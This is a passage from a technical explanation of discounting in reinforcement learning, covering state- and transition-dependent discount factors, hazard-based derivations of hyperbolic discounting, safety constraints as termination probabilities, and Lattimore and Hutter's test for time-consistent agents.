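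| Plan | Intended utility | Value with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the low path | 100 | 100 |
| Start in the middle, drop at once | 80 | 80 |
| Start in the middle, drop after one step | 70 | 70 |
| Stay in the middle | 0 | -20 |
| Start high, drop twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| Start high, wait one step, then drop twice | 60 | 60 |
| Stay high | 50 | -30 |

Let x be the reward for a step along the middle path and y the reward for a step along the high path. Waiting one step in the middle and then following the plan worth 80 is worth 70, so x + 80γ = 70. Waiting one step on the high path and then following the plan worth 70 is worth 60, so y + 70γ = 60. Subtracting gives x - y = 10(1 - γ). Staying in the middle forever is worth x/(1 - γ), and staying high forever is worth y/(1 - γ). Staying in the middle is therefore worth exactly 10 more at every γ, whereas the designer wanted staying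 high to be worth 50 more.

Letting the discount factor vary by transition solves the problem. A step along the high path can have a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5, and a step along the middle path a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875, while the other transitions keep a factor of 0.9. Staying on the high path is then worth 25/(1 - 0.5) = 50, and waiting one step there is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60. Staying on the middle path is worth 0, and waiting one step there is worth 0.875 × 80 = 70.

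A perfect agent can still follow the best policy with a constant gamma. Pitis proves that for any gamma below 1, there is a reward function that makes the intended best policy optimal and gives it the right values. In the cliff example, the constant-gamma agent correctly drops to the low path immediately and is wrong only in how it ranks the worse plans.

That ranking matters if the agent can't learn the best policy, as often happens with function approximation. Suppose the agent never learns to drop from the middle path to the low one. From the high path, it can stay for a utility of 50 or drop to the middle for a utility of -2. With gamma at 0.9, it values staying at -30 and dropping at -20, so it drops and gets 52 less utility than if it had stayed.

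### Which preferences lead to a varying factor

Pitis derives varying discount factors from seven axioms about a rational agent's preferences. The agent ranks pairs of a starting state and a policy, as well as lotteries over such pairs. Four of the axioms come from standard expected utility theory: preferences don't contradict each other, they are transitive, mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change their order, and small enough changes in probability don't reverse a strict preference. The agent must also value two policies equally if they produce identical behaviour, and what it does far enough in the future must stop mattering.

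The remaining axiom, dynamic consistency, does most of the work. It requires the agent to rank plans for the next step onwards in the same order before and after it takes its current action. The agent therefore has two utility functions over the same plans, one from before the action and one from after it, and they agree on every lottery. Two expected-utility functions that agree on every lottery can differ only by a shift and a positive scale, so

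U(before) = shift + scale × E[U(after)]

The shift is the reward and the scale is the discount factor. The axioms don't require the scale to be the same for every state and action, so a constant gamma is an additional assumption.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, reach a similar result from preferences over finite histories of observations and actions. Sutton's reward hypothesis is that maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal can express every goal. The four expected-utility axioms are enough if rewards may depend on the whole history, because the designer can reward each step by the change in utility it causes. To make the reward depend only on the latest transition, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, putting the same transition in front of two histories multiplies the strength of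 the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that transition.

They express this strength through lotteries. If the factor is 1/2, the agent must be indifferent between these two:

- a 2/3 chance of the transition followed by A, and a 1/3 chance of B
- a 2/3 chance of the transition followed by B, and a 1/3 chance of A

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a reward and a factor between 0 and 1 for each transition can represent them.

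### Factors above 1

Pitis's axioms allow a discount factor above 1 as long as the agent discounts in the long run. Suppose that an agent trying to stay on the high path has a 50% chance of slipping to the middle, and that each attempt has a reward of 25 and a discount factor of 1.2. After a slip, the agent drops to the low path, which is worth 80. Its utility U satisfies U = 25 + 1.2(0.5U + 0.5 × 80), so U is 182.5. The utility is finite because the chance of still being on the high path halves at each step, which more than offsets the factor of 1.2.

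Economists argued earlier that discount factors can't exceed 1, because repeating such a step forever would make utilities grow without limit. Pitis replies that some endless repetitions can't happen, and an agent needn't have preferences about them. For example, a chess player doesn't have to evaluate a game in which one player makes the same pawn move every turn. Bowling and colleagues build the upper limit of 1 into their new axiom. They also show that a weaker axiom, which requires only that adding the same first transition to two histories never changes their order, allows any positive factor. The limit is therefore a separate assumption about patience, and a designer who drops it also loses White's guarantees, which assume factors of at most 1.

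### Why varying factors don't cause preference reversals

In the earlier choice between 100 and 110 one step later, the hyperbolic agent reversed its preference because the ratio for the extra step fell as that step got closer.

A transition-dependent factor stays with its transition instead of moving along with the agent, like the weight on Strotz's birthday champagne. If the extra step has a factor of 0.95, the later reward is worth 104.5 when the agent reaches the choice, compared with 100 for the sooner one, so the agent waits. Thirty steps earlier, both options have the same thirty factors in front of them. Those factors can differ from one another, with values such as 0.9, 0.2 and 1, but they multiply 100 and 104.5 equally, so the agent already plans to wait.

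The argument requires the factors to be positive and fixed, so it doesn't apply if the designer adjusts them during training. A factor of 0 on a transition can't reverse a preference either, but it makes the agent indifferent between all plans for the time after that transition. The agent could then hold a poor plan for its next episode and abandon it once the episode starts.

### Where a critic can object

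A person who really discounts hyperbolically would reject the axiom of dynamic consistency, because it rules out preference reversals. Pitis attributes such violations in humans to limited reasoning ability. That is a reasonable position for someone designing an agent, but it excludes by assumption the preferences that hyperbolic discounting describes, so the axioms can't show that those preferences are mistaken.

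Temporal γ-indifference fails for some goals that involve risk. Suppose an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives a mean total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the designer subtracts more than 2 from the mean for each unit of variance, the second policy is better, but it requires the agent to remember the first reward. Bowling and colleagues note that the designer can fix this by adding that reward to the state.

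Limits on average behaviour are harder to accommodate because they violate the axiom about mixing. If a robot may average at most 0.1 collisions a day, a plan with 5 deliveries and no collisions is better than one with 8 deliveries and 0.2 collisions, because the second breaks the limit. Mixing each plan equally with a third plan that has 1 delivery and no collisions reverses this order. The first mixture averages 3 deliveries and no collisions, and the second averages 4.5 deliveries and 0.1 collisions. Both are within the limit, so the second is better because it has more deliveries.

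A more basic objection to the axioms is that some goals can't be compared. The axioms require the agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a designer who writes down a reward function accepts this requirement and should ask whether it suits the goal. The objection applies to rewards in general and doesn't favour a constant gamma over a varying one.

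### Tasks stated in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic is a formal language for specifying tasks such as "keep visiting rooms A and B, and never enter room C". Software translates the task's formula into an automaton, a state machine that tracks progress through the task, and the designer adds the automaton's state to the agent's state. For many formulas, the agent succeeds if it visits certain states, called accepting states, infinitely often. The designer wants the policy with the highest probability of success.

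Giving a reward of 1 for each accepting visit and using a constant gamma can select the wrong policy. Suppose a safe route always succeeds but gives an accepting visit only every 100 steps, while a risky route succeeds 60 per cent of the time and then gives one every step. With gamma at 0.99, the safe route has a discounted value of about 1.6 and the risky one 60. Raising gamma doesn't help, because the risky route also has the higher average reward, 0.6 per step against 0.01.

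A varying discount factor can reward the agent for success rather than for the number of visits. Each accepting visit gives a reward of 1 - β and has a factor of β, while all other transitions give no reward and have a factor of 1. A run with infinitely many accepting visits is then worth (1 - β)(1 + β + β² + …) = 1, however far apart the visits are. With β at 0.99, a run with only three visits is worth about 0.03. The safe route is now worth 1 and the risky one 0.6, which are their probabilities of success.

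A learning agent still has difficulty with loops that never reach an accepting state. In such a loop, a factor of exactly 1 reduces the Bellman equation to v = v, which any number satisfies, while a factor slightly below 1 forces the value to 0. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) combines rewards with state-dependent factors and proves that each state's value approaches the probability of success as gamma approaches 1. *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Maximum Probabilistic Satisfaction* (2020) also designs its rewards and factors to maximize that probability.

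Later work extends the method to settings with opponents and to forbidden states. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) discounts more heavily in states that the agent should avoid and gives no reward there, which reduces the value of later visits to accepting states. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (2023) proves that some combination of gamma and an upper limit on rewards makes the policy with the highest return also the most likely to succeed. Like Blackwell's theorem, this result guarantees that suitable settings exist, but the designer must still find them. Researchers are still working on state-dependent discounting more generally, as in *AdaGamma* (2026).

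### Safety constraints as a chance of termination

*CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart et al., 2024) uses a varying discount factor to teach a four-legged robot to respect safety limits. Breaking a limit gives the robot a probability δ of losing all its rewards from that step on. Instead of sampling this loss, the learning algorithm can multiply gamma by 1 - δ, which has the same expected effect. The simulation continues after a limit is broken, so the robot can still learn how to recover.

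The probability grows with the size of the violation. For each limit, the algorithm divides the current violation by a running average of the worst recent ones, then multiplies the result by that limit's maximum probability. δ is the largest result across all limits. The maximum probability is 1 for hard limits, such as the one on knee collisions. For soft limits, such as the one on motor torque, it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. Late in training, a torque violation half as large as the running average gives a δ of 0.125, so with gamma at 0.99 the discount factor for that step is 0.866.

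The method works only if rewards are never negative. A robot that expected to lose 1 at every step would gain by breaking a limit, because that would cut off its future losses. *SoloParkour* (2024), which uses the same objective for a robot that navigates by sight, adds a bonus of 0.5 per step and sets any negative total to 0.

Chane-Sane and colleagues compared four methods in simulation on flat ground, with four training runs each.

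| Method | Total reward | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation ends all rewards | 0 | – |
| Graded probability, every limit hard | 0 | – |
| N-P3O, which penalizes violations separately | 593 | 8% |
| Graded probability, hard and soft limits | 683 | 0.5% |

The strict methods probably failed because an untrained robot almost always breaks some limit, so it gets no reward to learn from. The comparison with N-P3O is less certain, because Chane-Sane and colleagues wrote their own version of it and had to turn two of the limits into rewards to make it learn.

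The team then tested the trained policies on a real robot, with 40 attempts at each of four obstacles. The robot succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time. In another version, the team replaced the reward for following speed commands with another constraint. Success rose to 91 per cent, mostly because the robot climbed stairs sideways more readily, but it also exceeded the torque limit more often, 1.7 per cent of the time.

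These violations show that a discount, unlike a strict limit, can be outweighed by higher rewards. With δ at 0.25, breaking a soft limit once reduces the robot's future return by a quarter, so a violation is still worthwhile if it raises later rewards by more than a third. The designer can raise δ to make such violations rarer, but the failed runs with only hard limits show that the robot may then learn nothing.

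## Deriving a discount function from the risk that rewards stop

Chane-Sane and colleagues lowered the discount factor for a single step according to a robot's chance of losing all its later rewards. The same idea can produce a whole discount function. Suppose an agent values rewards equally whenever they arrive but may break down before it collects them. The expected value of a reward t steps away is then its size times the probability that the agent is still running at that point. That probability is the discount weight, so a belief about the risk determines the discount function.

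### When the hazard is known

Write S(t) for the probability that the agent survives until time t. The hazard rate is the risk per unit of time that the agent stops receiving rewards, given that it hasn't stopped yet. In continuous time it equals -S′(t)/S(t). If the hazard is a known constant λ, then

S(t) = e^(-λt) = γ^t, with γ = e^(-λ)

A hazard of 0.05 corresponds to a gamma of 0.951 and an average lifetime of 20 steps. Fedus and colleagues show that an agent that discounts by gamma and faces no risk assigns the same values as an agent that doesn't discount but survives each step with probability gamma. This holds for every policy, state and action if the agent is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about expected reward.

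A designer who both simulates the risk that rewards stop and discounts for it counts that risk twice. If a simulator ends episodes at a hazard of 0.05 per step and the agent also discounts by 0.951 per step, the effective discount factor is 0.905 and the effective horizon falls from about 20 steps to about 10.

### When the hazard is unknown

Suppose the hazard is either 0.01 or 0.09 per step, with equal probability. The mean is 0.05, but the chance of surviving 100 steps is the average of e^(-1) and e^(-9), or about 0.18, compared with 0.007 for a known hazard of 0.05. Almost all of the 0.18 comes from the low hazard, because surviving that long is very unlikely under the high one. Uncertainty about the hazard therefore makes the discount weights fall more slowly at long delays.

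Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, applied this averaging to a continuous range of hazards. Let the agent's prior belief be an exponential distribution with mean k, so that the density at λ is (1/k)e^(-λ/k). Low hazards are then the most likely, but the agent rules out none. Its chance of surviving until t is

S(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(-λ/k) e^(-λt) dλ = (1/k) ∫ e^(-λ(1/k + t)) dλ

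where λ runs from 0 to infinity. The integral of e^(-cλ) over that range is 1/c, and here c is 1/k + t, so

S(t) = (1/k) × 1/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

This is hyperbolic discounting, and its steepness k is the mean of the prior. Other priors give other discount functions. The table compares four priors with the same mean hazard of 0.05.

| Belief about the hazard | Weight at delay t | t = 20 | t = 100 | t = 1,000 |
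|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, λ = 0.05 | e^(-λt) | 0.37 | 0.007 | below 10⁻²¹ |
| Gamma distribution, α = 2, β = 40 | 1/(1 + t/β)^α | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.001 |
| Uniform between 0 and k, k = 0.1 | (1 - e^(-kt))/(kt) | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Exponential, mean k = 0.05 | 1/(1 + kt) | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

All four weights are about 0.95 at a delay of one step. They diverge at longer delays, where they depend on how much prior probability is on hazards near zero.

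The gamma distribution has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/β. It produces the power discounting that Lattimore and Hutter recommend, with α as the power, and the exponential prior is the special case α = 1. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that the value of bounded rewards is always finite when α is above 1 but can be infinite otherwise. The reason is that, under the hazard interpretation, the sum of the weights is roughly the agent's expected lifetime. This is 40 steps for the gamma distribution in the table. The exponential prior has the same mean hazard, but it makes very low hazards so likely that the expected lifetime is infinite.

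### Learning from having survived

An agent that has run for 100 steps without breaking down has evidence that its hazard is low. By Bayes' rule, after n steps it should multiply the prior density at each λ by e^(-λn), the chance of surviving that long at that hazard. The result is proportional to e^(-λ(1/k + n)), which is another exponential distribution, with mean

1/(1/k + n) = k/(1 + kn)

With k = 0.05, the mean hazard falls to 0.025 after 20 steps and to 0.008 after 100. The agent still discounts hyperbolically, but less steeply. Replacing k with the new mean gives the weight on a reward t steps further on:

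1/(1 + kt/(1 + kn)) = (1 + kn)/(1 + k(n + t))

After n steps, rewards at two fixed dates a and b have weights (1 + kn)/(1 + ka) and (1 + kn)/(1 + kb). The second weight divided by the first is (1 + ka)/(1 + kb), which doesn't depend on n, so the agent's preference between the two rewards never reverses.

An agent that resets its belief to the prior at every step behaves differently. The table shows how the two agents value a reward of 100 at step 100 and a reward of 110 at step 105, with k = 0.05.

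| Current step | Updates on survival: 100 against 110 | Resets its prior: 100 against 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7 against 17.6 | 16.7 against 17.6 |
| 70 | 75.0 against 79.2 | 40.0 against 40.0 |
| 100 | 100 against 105.6 | 100 against 88.0 |

Both agents start out planning to wait for the reward of 110. The one that resets gives up the plan after step 70, because it returns to its initial belief about the hazard even though surviving this long is evidence that the hazard is low. Resetting would make sense if the environment drew a new hazard at every step, but then the chance of surviving each step would be a constant 1/(1 + k) on average, and the agent should discount exponentially with gamma at 0.952. So no stable belief about risk justifies applying 1/(1 + kt) afresh at every step. Resetting at the start of each episode is fine if each episode has its own hazard, the setting that Fedus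 and colleagues analyse.

An agent that updates its estimate of the risk must have the number of elapsed steps in its state, since its policy depends on how long it has survived. The designer can then give step n its own discount factor, (1 + kn)/(1 + k(n + 1)), and use the recursion for varying factors. For k = 0.05, the factor rises from 0.952 at the first step to 0.992 after 100 steps.

Schultheis and colleagues trained agents of this kind in two simulations. In one, the agent could spend its income for an immediate reward or invest it for later interest. It spent at first and invested later, when its estimate of the risk had fallen. In the other, the agent moved along a line towards a small reward nearby, stayed there for a while, then left for a larger one further away. These changes, which Schultheis and colleagues call preference reversals, go from impatience to patience, and the agent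 could have planned them from the start.

In *Diminishing Impatience*, Halevy (2005) proves more generally that a person who updates on survival by Bayes' rule keeps to their plans whatever form the hazard takes, provided that any discounting they do for reasons other than risk is exponential. The result depends on survival being evidence about the uncertain quantity. Halevy notes that Martin Weitzman used similar mathematics for a constant but unknown discount rate, and that this version leads to inconsistent choices. Being alive next year is not evidence about the right interest rate, so an investor has no reason to revise the weights on the possible rates.

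Sozou's model is consistent with the human evidence, because the subjects stated their near and distant preferences at the same time. But Collins points out in *Evolution and irrationality* that someone who follows the model and chooses two bottles of wine in 31 days over one bottle in 30 days would not change their mind on day 30. Collins also doubts that the model explains experiments in which payment was nearly certain.

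### Uncertainty about when a reward arrives

In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Dasgupta and Maskin (2005) wanted to explain why people do change their minds. In February, most people would probably choose seven hours of tax paperwork on 1 April over eight hours on 15 April, but as 1 April approaches, they put it off until 15 April. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that "hyperbolic discounting" can describe choices in two separate problems, as in Sozou's model, or choices in one problem at two different times, as in the tax example.

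They argue that Sozou's model predicts the opposite of procrastination, because a person who sees that the task hasn't gone away should discount the future less and become more determined to do it early. This claim is too strong if a single event, such as the repeal of the tax, would cancel both dates, because the ratio between the two weights is then constant and the person's preference stays equally strong.

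Their own model makes the timing of a reward uncertain. A blackbird can watch a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, but not both. The berries have a value V and will most likely ripen at time T, but they may ripen earlier, with the same probability q per day on every day before T. Crows may eat them first, at a known constant hazard r. At the start, watching a bush is worth

V [ ∫ q e^(-rt) dt + (1 - qT) e^(-rT) ]

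where t runs from 0 to T. The first term covers early ripening and the second covers ripening at T. Suppose the raspberries are worth 100 and will probably ripen on day 10, and the blackberries are worth 125 and will probably ripen on day 20. With q at 0.04 and r at 0.05 per day, the values change as follows if nothing ripens.

| Day | Raspberries | Blackberries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.9 | 72.4 |
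| 5 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| 8 | 91.0 | 86.5 |

The bird starts at the blackberry bush and moves to the raspberry bush soon after day 5. Each day without ripe fruit raises the value of both bushes by bringing their likely ripening dates closer, but lowers it by removing one chance of an early meal. When the two bushes are equally valuable, the rise is the same for both, but the fall is larger for the blackberry bush because its meal is larger. The raspberry bush therefore becomes the more valuable of the two.

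The blackbird discounts exponentially throughout. It switches because it has learned that the blackberries didn't ripen early, whereas a hyperbolic agent that reverses its preference has learned nothing new about the rewards. The blackbird has no reason to prevent itself from switching, since its best plan from the beginning was to watch the blackberries and move if none had ripened. After an uneventful wait, Sozou's agent lowers its estimate of the hazard, while the blackbird expects the blackberries to ripen later than it first thought.

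Dasgupta and Maskin extend the result to other patterns of early arrival, but not all. If there is a period when only the sooner reward could arrive early, waiting through that period would make the sooner reward less attractive, and the switch might not happen.

The switch becomes a mistake when an animal with this habit faces rewards that can't arrive early. In experiments in the 1970s, pigeons chose between a small meal soon and a larger one later, and could change their choice while waiting. They could also peck a key that removed the option to change. Few pecked it regularly at first, and most of the birds that learned to had often switched to the small meal. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution gave the pigeons an urge suited to uncertain timing, and that they learned to block it when the timing was fixed. An artificial agent could acquire a similar habit if its rewards sometimes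 arrived ahead of schedule during training, so a switch in a later test wouldn't prove that it discounts hyperbolically.

### Hazards that depend on age or behaviour

Sozou's model assumes that the hazard is constant but unknown to the agent. But machines wear out, and human mortality rises with age after childhood. Halevy accounts for this by separating a person's unknown frailty from the effect of ageing. Surviving lowers the estimate of frailty while ageing raises the risk, so the expected hazard falls only while the drop in estimated frailty has the larger effect.

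For example, suppose a robot's hazard is λ + 0.0001t, where λ has an exponential prior with mean 0.05. Its expected hazard after t steps is 0.05/(1 + 0.05t) + 0.0001t. This falls from 0.05 to 0.018 over the first 80 steps, then rises. The weight on a distant reward therefore falls faster than under the hyperbolic formula, but the robot still keeps to its plans, by Halevy's theorem.

Fedus and colleagues note a more serious limit. The hazard may depend on the agent's policy. Suppose a robot can take a safe job that pays 1 per step with a hazard of 0.01, or a dangerous one that pays 3 per step with a hazard of 0.05. Without any other discounting, the safe job has an expected total of about 100 and the dangerous one about 62. Yet if the same discount function is applied to both jobs, the dangerous one always has the higher discounted total, because it pays more at every step. The designer has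 to include the risk in the environment or give each transition its own discount factor.

### Whether the training environment contains the risk

Simulated environments often lack the kind of risk that would justify hyperbolic weights. Fedus and colleagues describe the risk in standard Atari games as narrow. The original games are deterministic, and researchers add randomness by delaying the start or sometimes repeating the agent's previous action. An agent can also create risk by exploring or by forgetting what it has learned, but the game stays much the same from one episode to the next. When the agent loses a life in training, its returns already reflect the lost rewards, so it needs no extra discount for that danger.

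Interpreting discounting as a response to hazard is more useful when the agent will face risks in deployment that were absent from training. Fedus and colleagues treat discounting as a way to prepare for such risks, and their Pathworld experiment trains an agent without hazard and then tests it with hazard. The benefit depends on how well the designer's prior matches the real risk.

A designer with enough data may not need a hyperbolic function. *Non-exponential Reward Discounting in Reinforcement Learning* (Ali, 2023) proposes estimating the hazard with survival analysis, the statistical study of how long things last, and then choosing a single discount factor γ to match. Suppose the designer starts with the exponential prior with mean 0.05, then observes 20 breakdowns in a total of 400 robot-steps. The updated belief is a gamma distribution with α = 21 and β = 420. Its mean is still 0.05,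 but the weight at a delay of 100 drops from 0.17 to 0.011, close to the 0.007 for a known hazard of 0.05.

This calculation assumes that all the robots share one hazard. If each robot has its own, data from the others shows how hazards vary across the fleet but not which hazard a new robot has. The new robot should start with discount weights that reflect this variation, then discount less steeply the longer it survives.

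## Checking whether an agent will keep to its plans

A designer can tell whether an agent might abandon its plans from the discount weights alone, before training or running it. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give a test for this and prove that it works. The test covers weights that depend only on delay and weights that change with the agent's age, which is the number of steps since it started.

### Agents that remember their whole history

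The test comes from the theory of universal agents, in which an agent has only its full history of actions, observations and rewards to go on. The theory doesn't assume that the agent can observe the environment's state. The environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward after any history and action.

AIXI, the best-known universal agent, is designed to act in an unknown environment. It assigns a prior probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate, updates those probabilities as it observes more, and takes the action with the highest expected return across all the environments. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so theorists use it as a model of an extremely capable agent. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which presents the theory, treats the choice of horizon as the only significant arbitrary part of the model.

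AIμ is the version of AIXI that already knows how its environment works, so it can't learn anything about this that would change its plans. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) ran this agent with several discount functions in a small simulated task.

### Weights that change with age

An agent at step k gives weight w(k, t) to a reward at step t. Lattimore and Hutter arrange these weights in an infinite table called a discount matrix, with one list for each age k. For a sliding discount function, w(k, t) = d(t - k). The next table shows part of the matrix for hyperbolic discounting with a steepness of 1.

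| Agent's age | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 2 | – | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | – | – | 1 | 1/2 |

The theorem compares each row with the first one. An agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each age k, there is a positive number α(k) such that

w(k, t) = α(k) w(1, t) for every step t from k onwards

The agent therefore keeps to its plans only if its later weights are its first weights for the remaining steps, all multiplied by the same number. The hyperbolic agent fails at age 2 because no single number turns the rest of the first row into the second. The Bellman recursion fails for hyperbolic weights for the same reason.

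### Why the test works

An agent is consistent if its discount weights are only rescaled over time. Rescaling multiplies the return of every remaining plan by the same positive number, so the plan with the highest return stays the same.

To prove the converse, suppose that an agent never changes its plans in any environment. Put it in an environment where its only choice, at step k, is between a reward of r₁ at step t₁ and a reward of r₂ at step t₂. Set the two rewards so that the agent is indifferent at step 1:

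w(1, t₁) r₁ = w(1, t₂) r₂

Both plans are then best at step 1. A consistent agent must still rank both as best at step k, so

w(k, t₁) r₁ = w(k, t₂) r₂

Dividing one equation by the other gives

w(k, t₂)/w(k, t₁) = w(1, t₂)/w(1, t₁)

The ratio between the two weights is therefore the same at both ages. This holds for every pair of steps with positive weights, so the two lists of weights differ only by a constant factor α(k). A step with no weight at age 1 must also have none later, because otherwise the agent's choices would start to depend on rewards that made no difference to its original plan.

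The hyperbolic agent, for example, is indifferent at age 1 between a reward of 2/3 at step 2 and a reward of 1 at step 3, since both are worth 1/3. At age 2 the rewards are worth 2/3 and 1/2, so it prefers the sooner one. If the sooner reward were slightly smaller, the agent would prefer the later reward at age 1 but switch to the sooner one at age 2.

The proof relies on ties, so the journal version, *General Time Consistent Discounting* (2014), defines consistency by the whole set of best plans at each age. An agent isn't inconsistent just because it breaks a tie differently at a later step.

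### Strotz's result

The theorem leaves only one form for a consistent agent whose weights depend on delay alone. Setting k = 2 and using w(k, t) = d(t - k) gives

d(t - 2) = α d(t - 1)

Each weight is therefore 1/α times the one before it. If we write γ for 1/α, then d(1) = γ d(0), d(2) = γ² d(0) and so on, which is exponential discounting. Lattimore and Hutter limit weights to between 0 and 1, so γ can't exceed 1. If γ is exactly 1, there is no discounting.

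Strotz reached this result in 1955 for continuous time and deterministic plans. Lattimore and Hutter use discrete time steps and allow random environments, and they expect their theorem to extend to continuous time with little effort. In both settings, a discount function that fails the test makes the agent change its plans in at least one environment, though not necessarily the one the designer has in mind.

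### Applying the test to each form

A quick check is to pick two steps and see whether the ratio of their weights changes as the agent gets older. The table shows the weight on step 11 divided by the weight on step 10.

| Form | Judged from step 1 | Judged from step 10 | Time-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | yes |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | no |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, γ = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.69 | no |
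| Power by delay, 1/(1 + delay)² | 0.83 | 0.25 | no |
| Constant horizon of 10 steps | 0 | 1 | no |
| Fixed lifetime of 1,000 steps | 1 | 1 | yes |
| No discounting | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Power by age, 1/t² | 0.83 | 0.83 | yes |

If the two ratios for a pair of steps differ, the agent is inconsistent. One pair with equal ratios isn't enough to prove that an agent is consistent, but the four consistent forms keep the same ratio for every pair with positive weights.

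As rewards approach, an agent with an inconsistent form of discounting may become less or more willing to wait, depending on the form. Hyperbolic, quasi-hyperbolic and delay-based power discounting make it less willing. A constant horizon of ten steps makes it more willing, because the agent at first ignores a reward at step 11, then gives it full weight once that step is within the horizon.

An agent that grows more patient with age can still be inconsistent. In *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, the agent gets a new gamma at each step and applies it to its whole future. If gamma is 0.9 when the agent starts and 0.99 ten steps later, the agent has a different goal at each age, even though it discounts exponentially at both. The transition-dependent discount factors in Pitis's work don't change the agent's goal in this way, because each factor stays attached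 to its own transition.

Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, describe the same boundary with two properties. Let D(s, t) be the weight at time s on a reward at time t, scaled so that D(s, s) = 1. The weights are multiplicative if discounting from t back to s in two stages gives the same result as discounting in one:

D(s, t) = D(s, u) D(u, t) for any time u in between

They are time-homogeneous if D(s, t) depends only on the delay, which is what makes a discount function sliding.

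| | Depends only on delay | Also depends on age |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative | exponential | power by age; hyperbolic weights updated on survival |
| Not multiplicative | hyperbolic; quasi-hyperbolic; constant horizon | a new gamma at every step; hyperbolic with changing steepness |

When all the weights are positive, discounting is multiplicative exactly when it passes Lattimore and Hutter's test. Scaling each row of the matrix to start at 1 turns their condition into w(k, t) = w(1, t)/w(1, k), which rearranges to the equation above.

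The two kinds of discount function that Ko and Huh distinguish cause different practical problems. A multiplicative function that depends on age still has a Bellman recursion, but the agent's best action can depend on the time as well as the state. With a hyperbolic function, the agent doesn't need to track the time, but the Bellman recursion fails, and there may be no plan that the agent's later selves will want to carry out.

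### Power discounting and growing horizons

The theorem also shows how to build a consistent agent. The designer can choose any list of non-negative weights for steps 1, 2, 3 and so on, and have the agent use that list at every age. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that a reward's weight then depends only on the step at which it arrives, so the agent doesn't change its mind about the reward.

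Power discounting by age uses the weights 1/t^p, with p above 1. In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter (2006) measures how far ahead an agent with these weights looks by its half-value horizon, the number of steps that contain half of all the weight still to come. The calculation is exact for the weights 1/(t(t + 1)), which are close to 1/t² when t is large. Each weight equals 1/t - 1/(t + 1), so the weights from step k onwards sum to 1/k, because all the other terms cancel. From step k + h onwards they sum to 1/(k + h), which is half of 1/k when h = k. An agent of age k therefore has a half-value horizon of k steps.

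| Weight on step t | Half-value horizon at age 10 | At age 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95^t | 14 | 14 |
| 1 up to step 2,000, then 0 | about 1,000 | about 500 |
| 1/t³ | about 4 | about 410 |
| 1/(t(t + 1)) | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1/t^1.1 | about 10,000 | about 1,000,000 |

The effective horizon used so far, 1/(1 - γ), is the sum of the remaining weights divided by the current one. For the weights 1/(t(t + 1)), this ratio is k + 1 at age k, so it also grows with age. Some functions give even longer horizons. For example, the weights 1/(t ln² t) have a half-value horizon of roughly the square of the agent's age. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* also describes weights based on the length of the shortest program that can output t, which give a horizon that grows faster than any computable function.

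Hutter finds power discounting appealing because the designer doesn't have to choose a time scale in advance. He compares it to human planning and suggests that people aged k rarely plan more than k years ahead.

A growing horizon also gives an agent more reason to explore. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. With a constant gamma, even an agent that reasons perfectly from its prior beliefs can settle on a worse machine forever, because more testing lowers its rewards now and raises them only over a long future to which it gives little weight. According to Lattimore and Hutter, an agent whose horizon keeps growing can avoid this under certain conditions, and its average loss per step then shrinks towards zero.

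Hutter also connects general discounting to average reward. He divides the return by the sum of the remaining weights, which makes it a weighted average of future rewards. If this average and the ordinary average of past rewards both converge as the agent ages, they converge to the same limit. This holds in any environment and for any weights that never increase and have a finite sum. For example, if the rewards come in blocks of one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on, the ordinary average approaches 1/2, and so does the weighted average with weights 1/(t(t + 1)). Under exponential discounting, the weighted average keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1, because the blocks eventually become much longer than the agent's horizon.

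Power discounting also has drawbacks. With weights of 1/t², a new agent is very impatient, since step 2 has only a quarter of the weight of step 1. The designer can avoid this by starting the count at 1,000 instead of 1, which raises the ratio of the second weight to the first to 0.998. The agent must also keep track of its age. If a restart sets the counter back to 1, the agent becomes impatient again and may drop its plans, which is the inconsistency that fixed weights were supposed to prevent.

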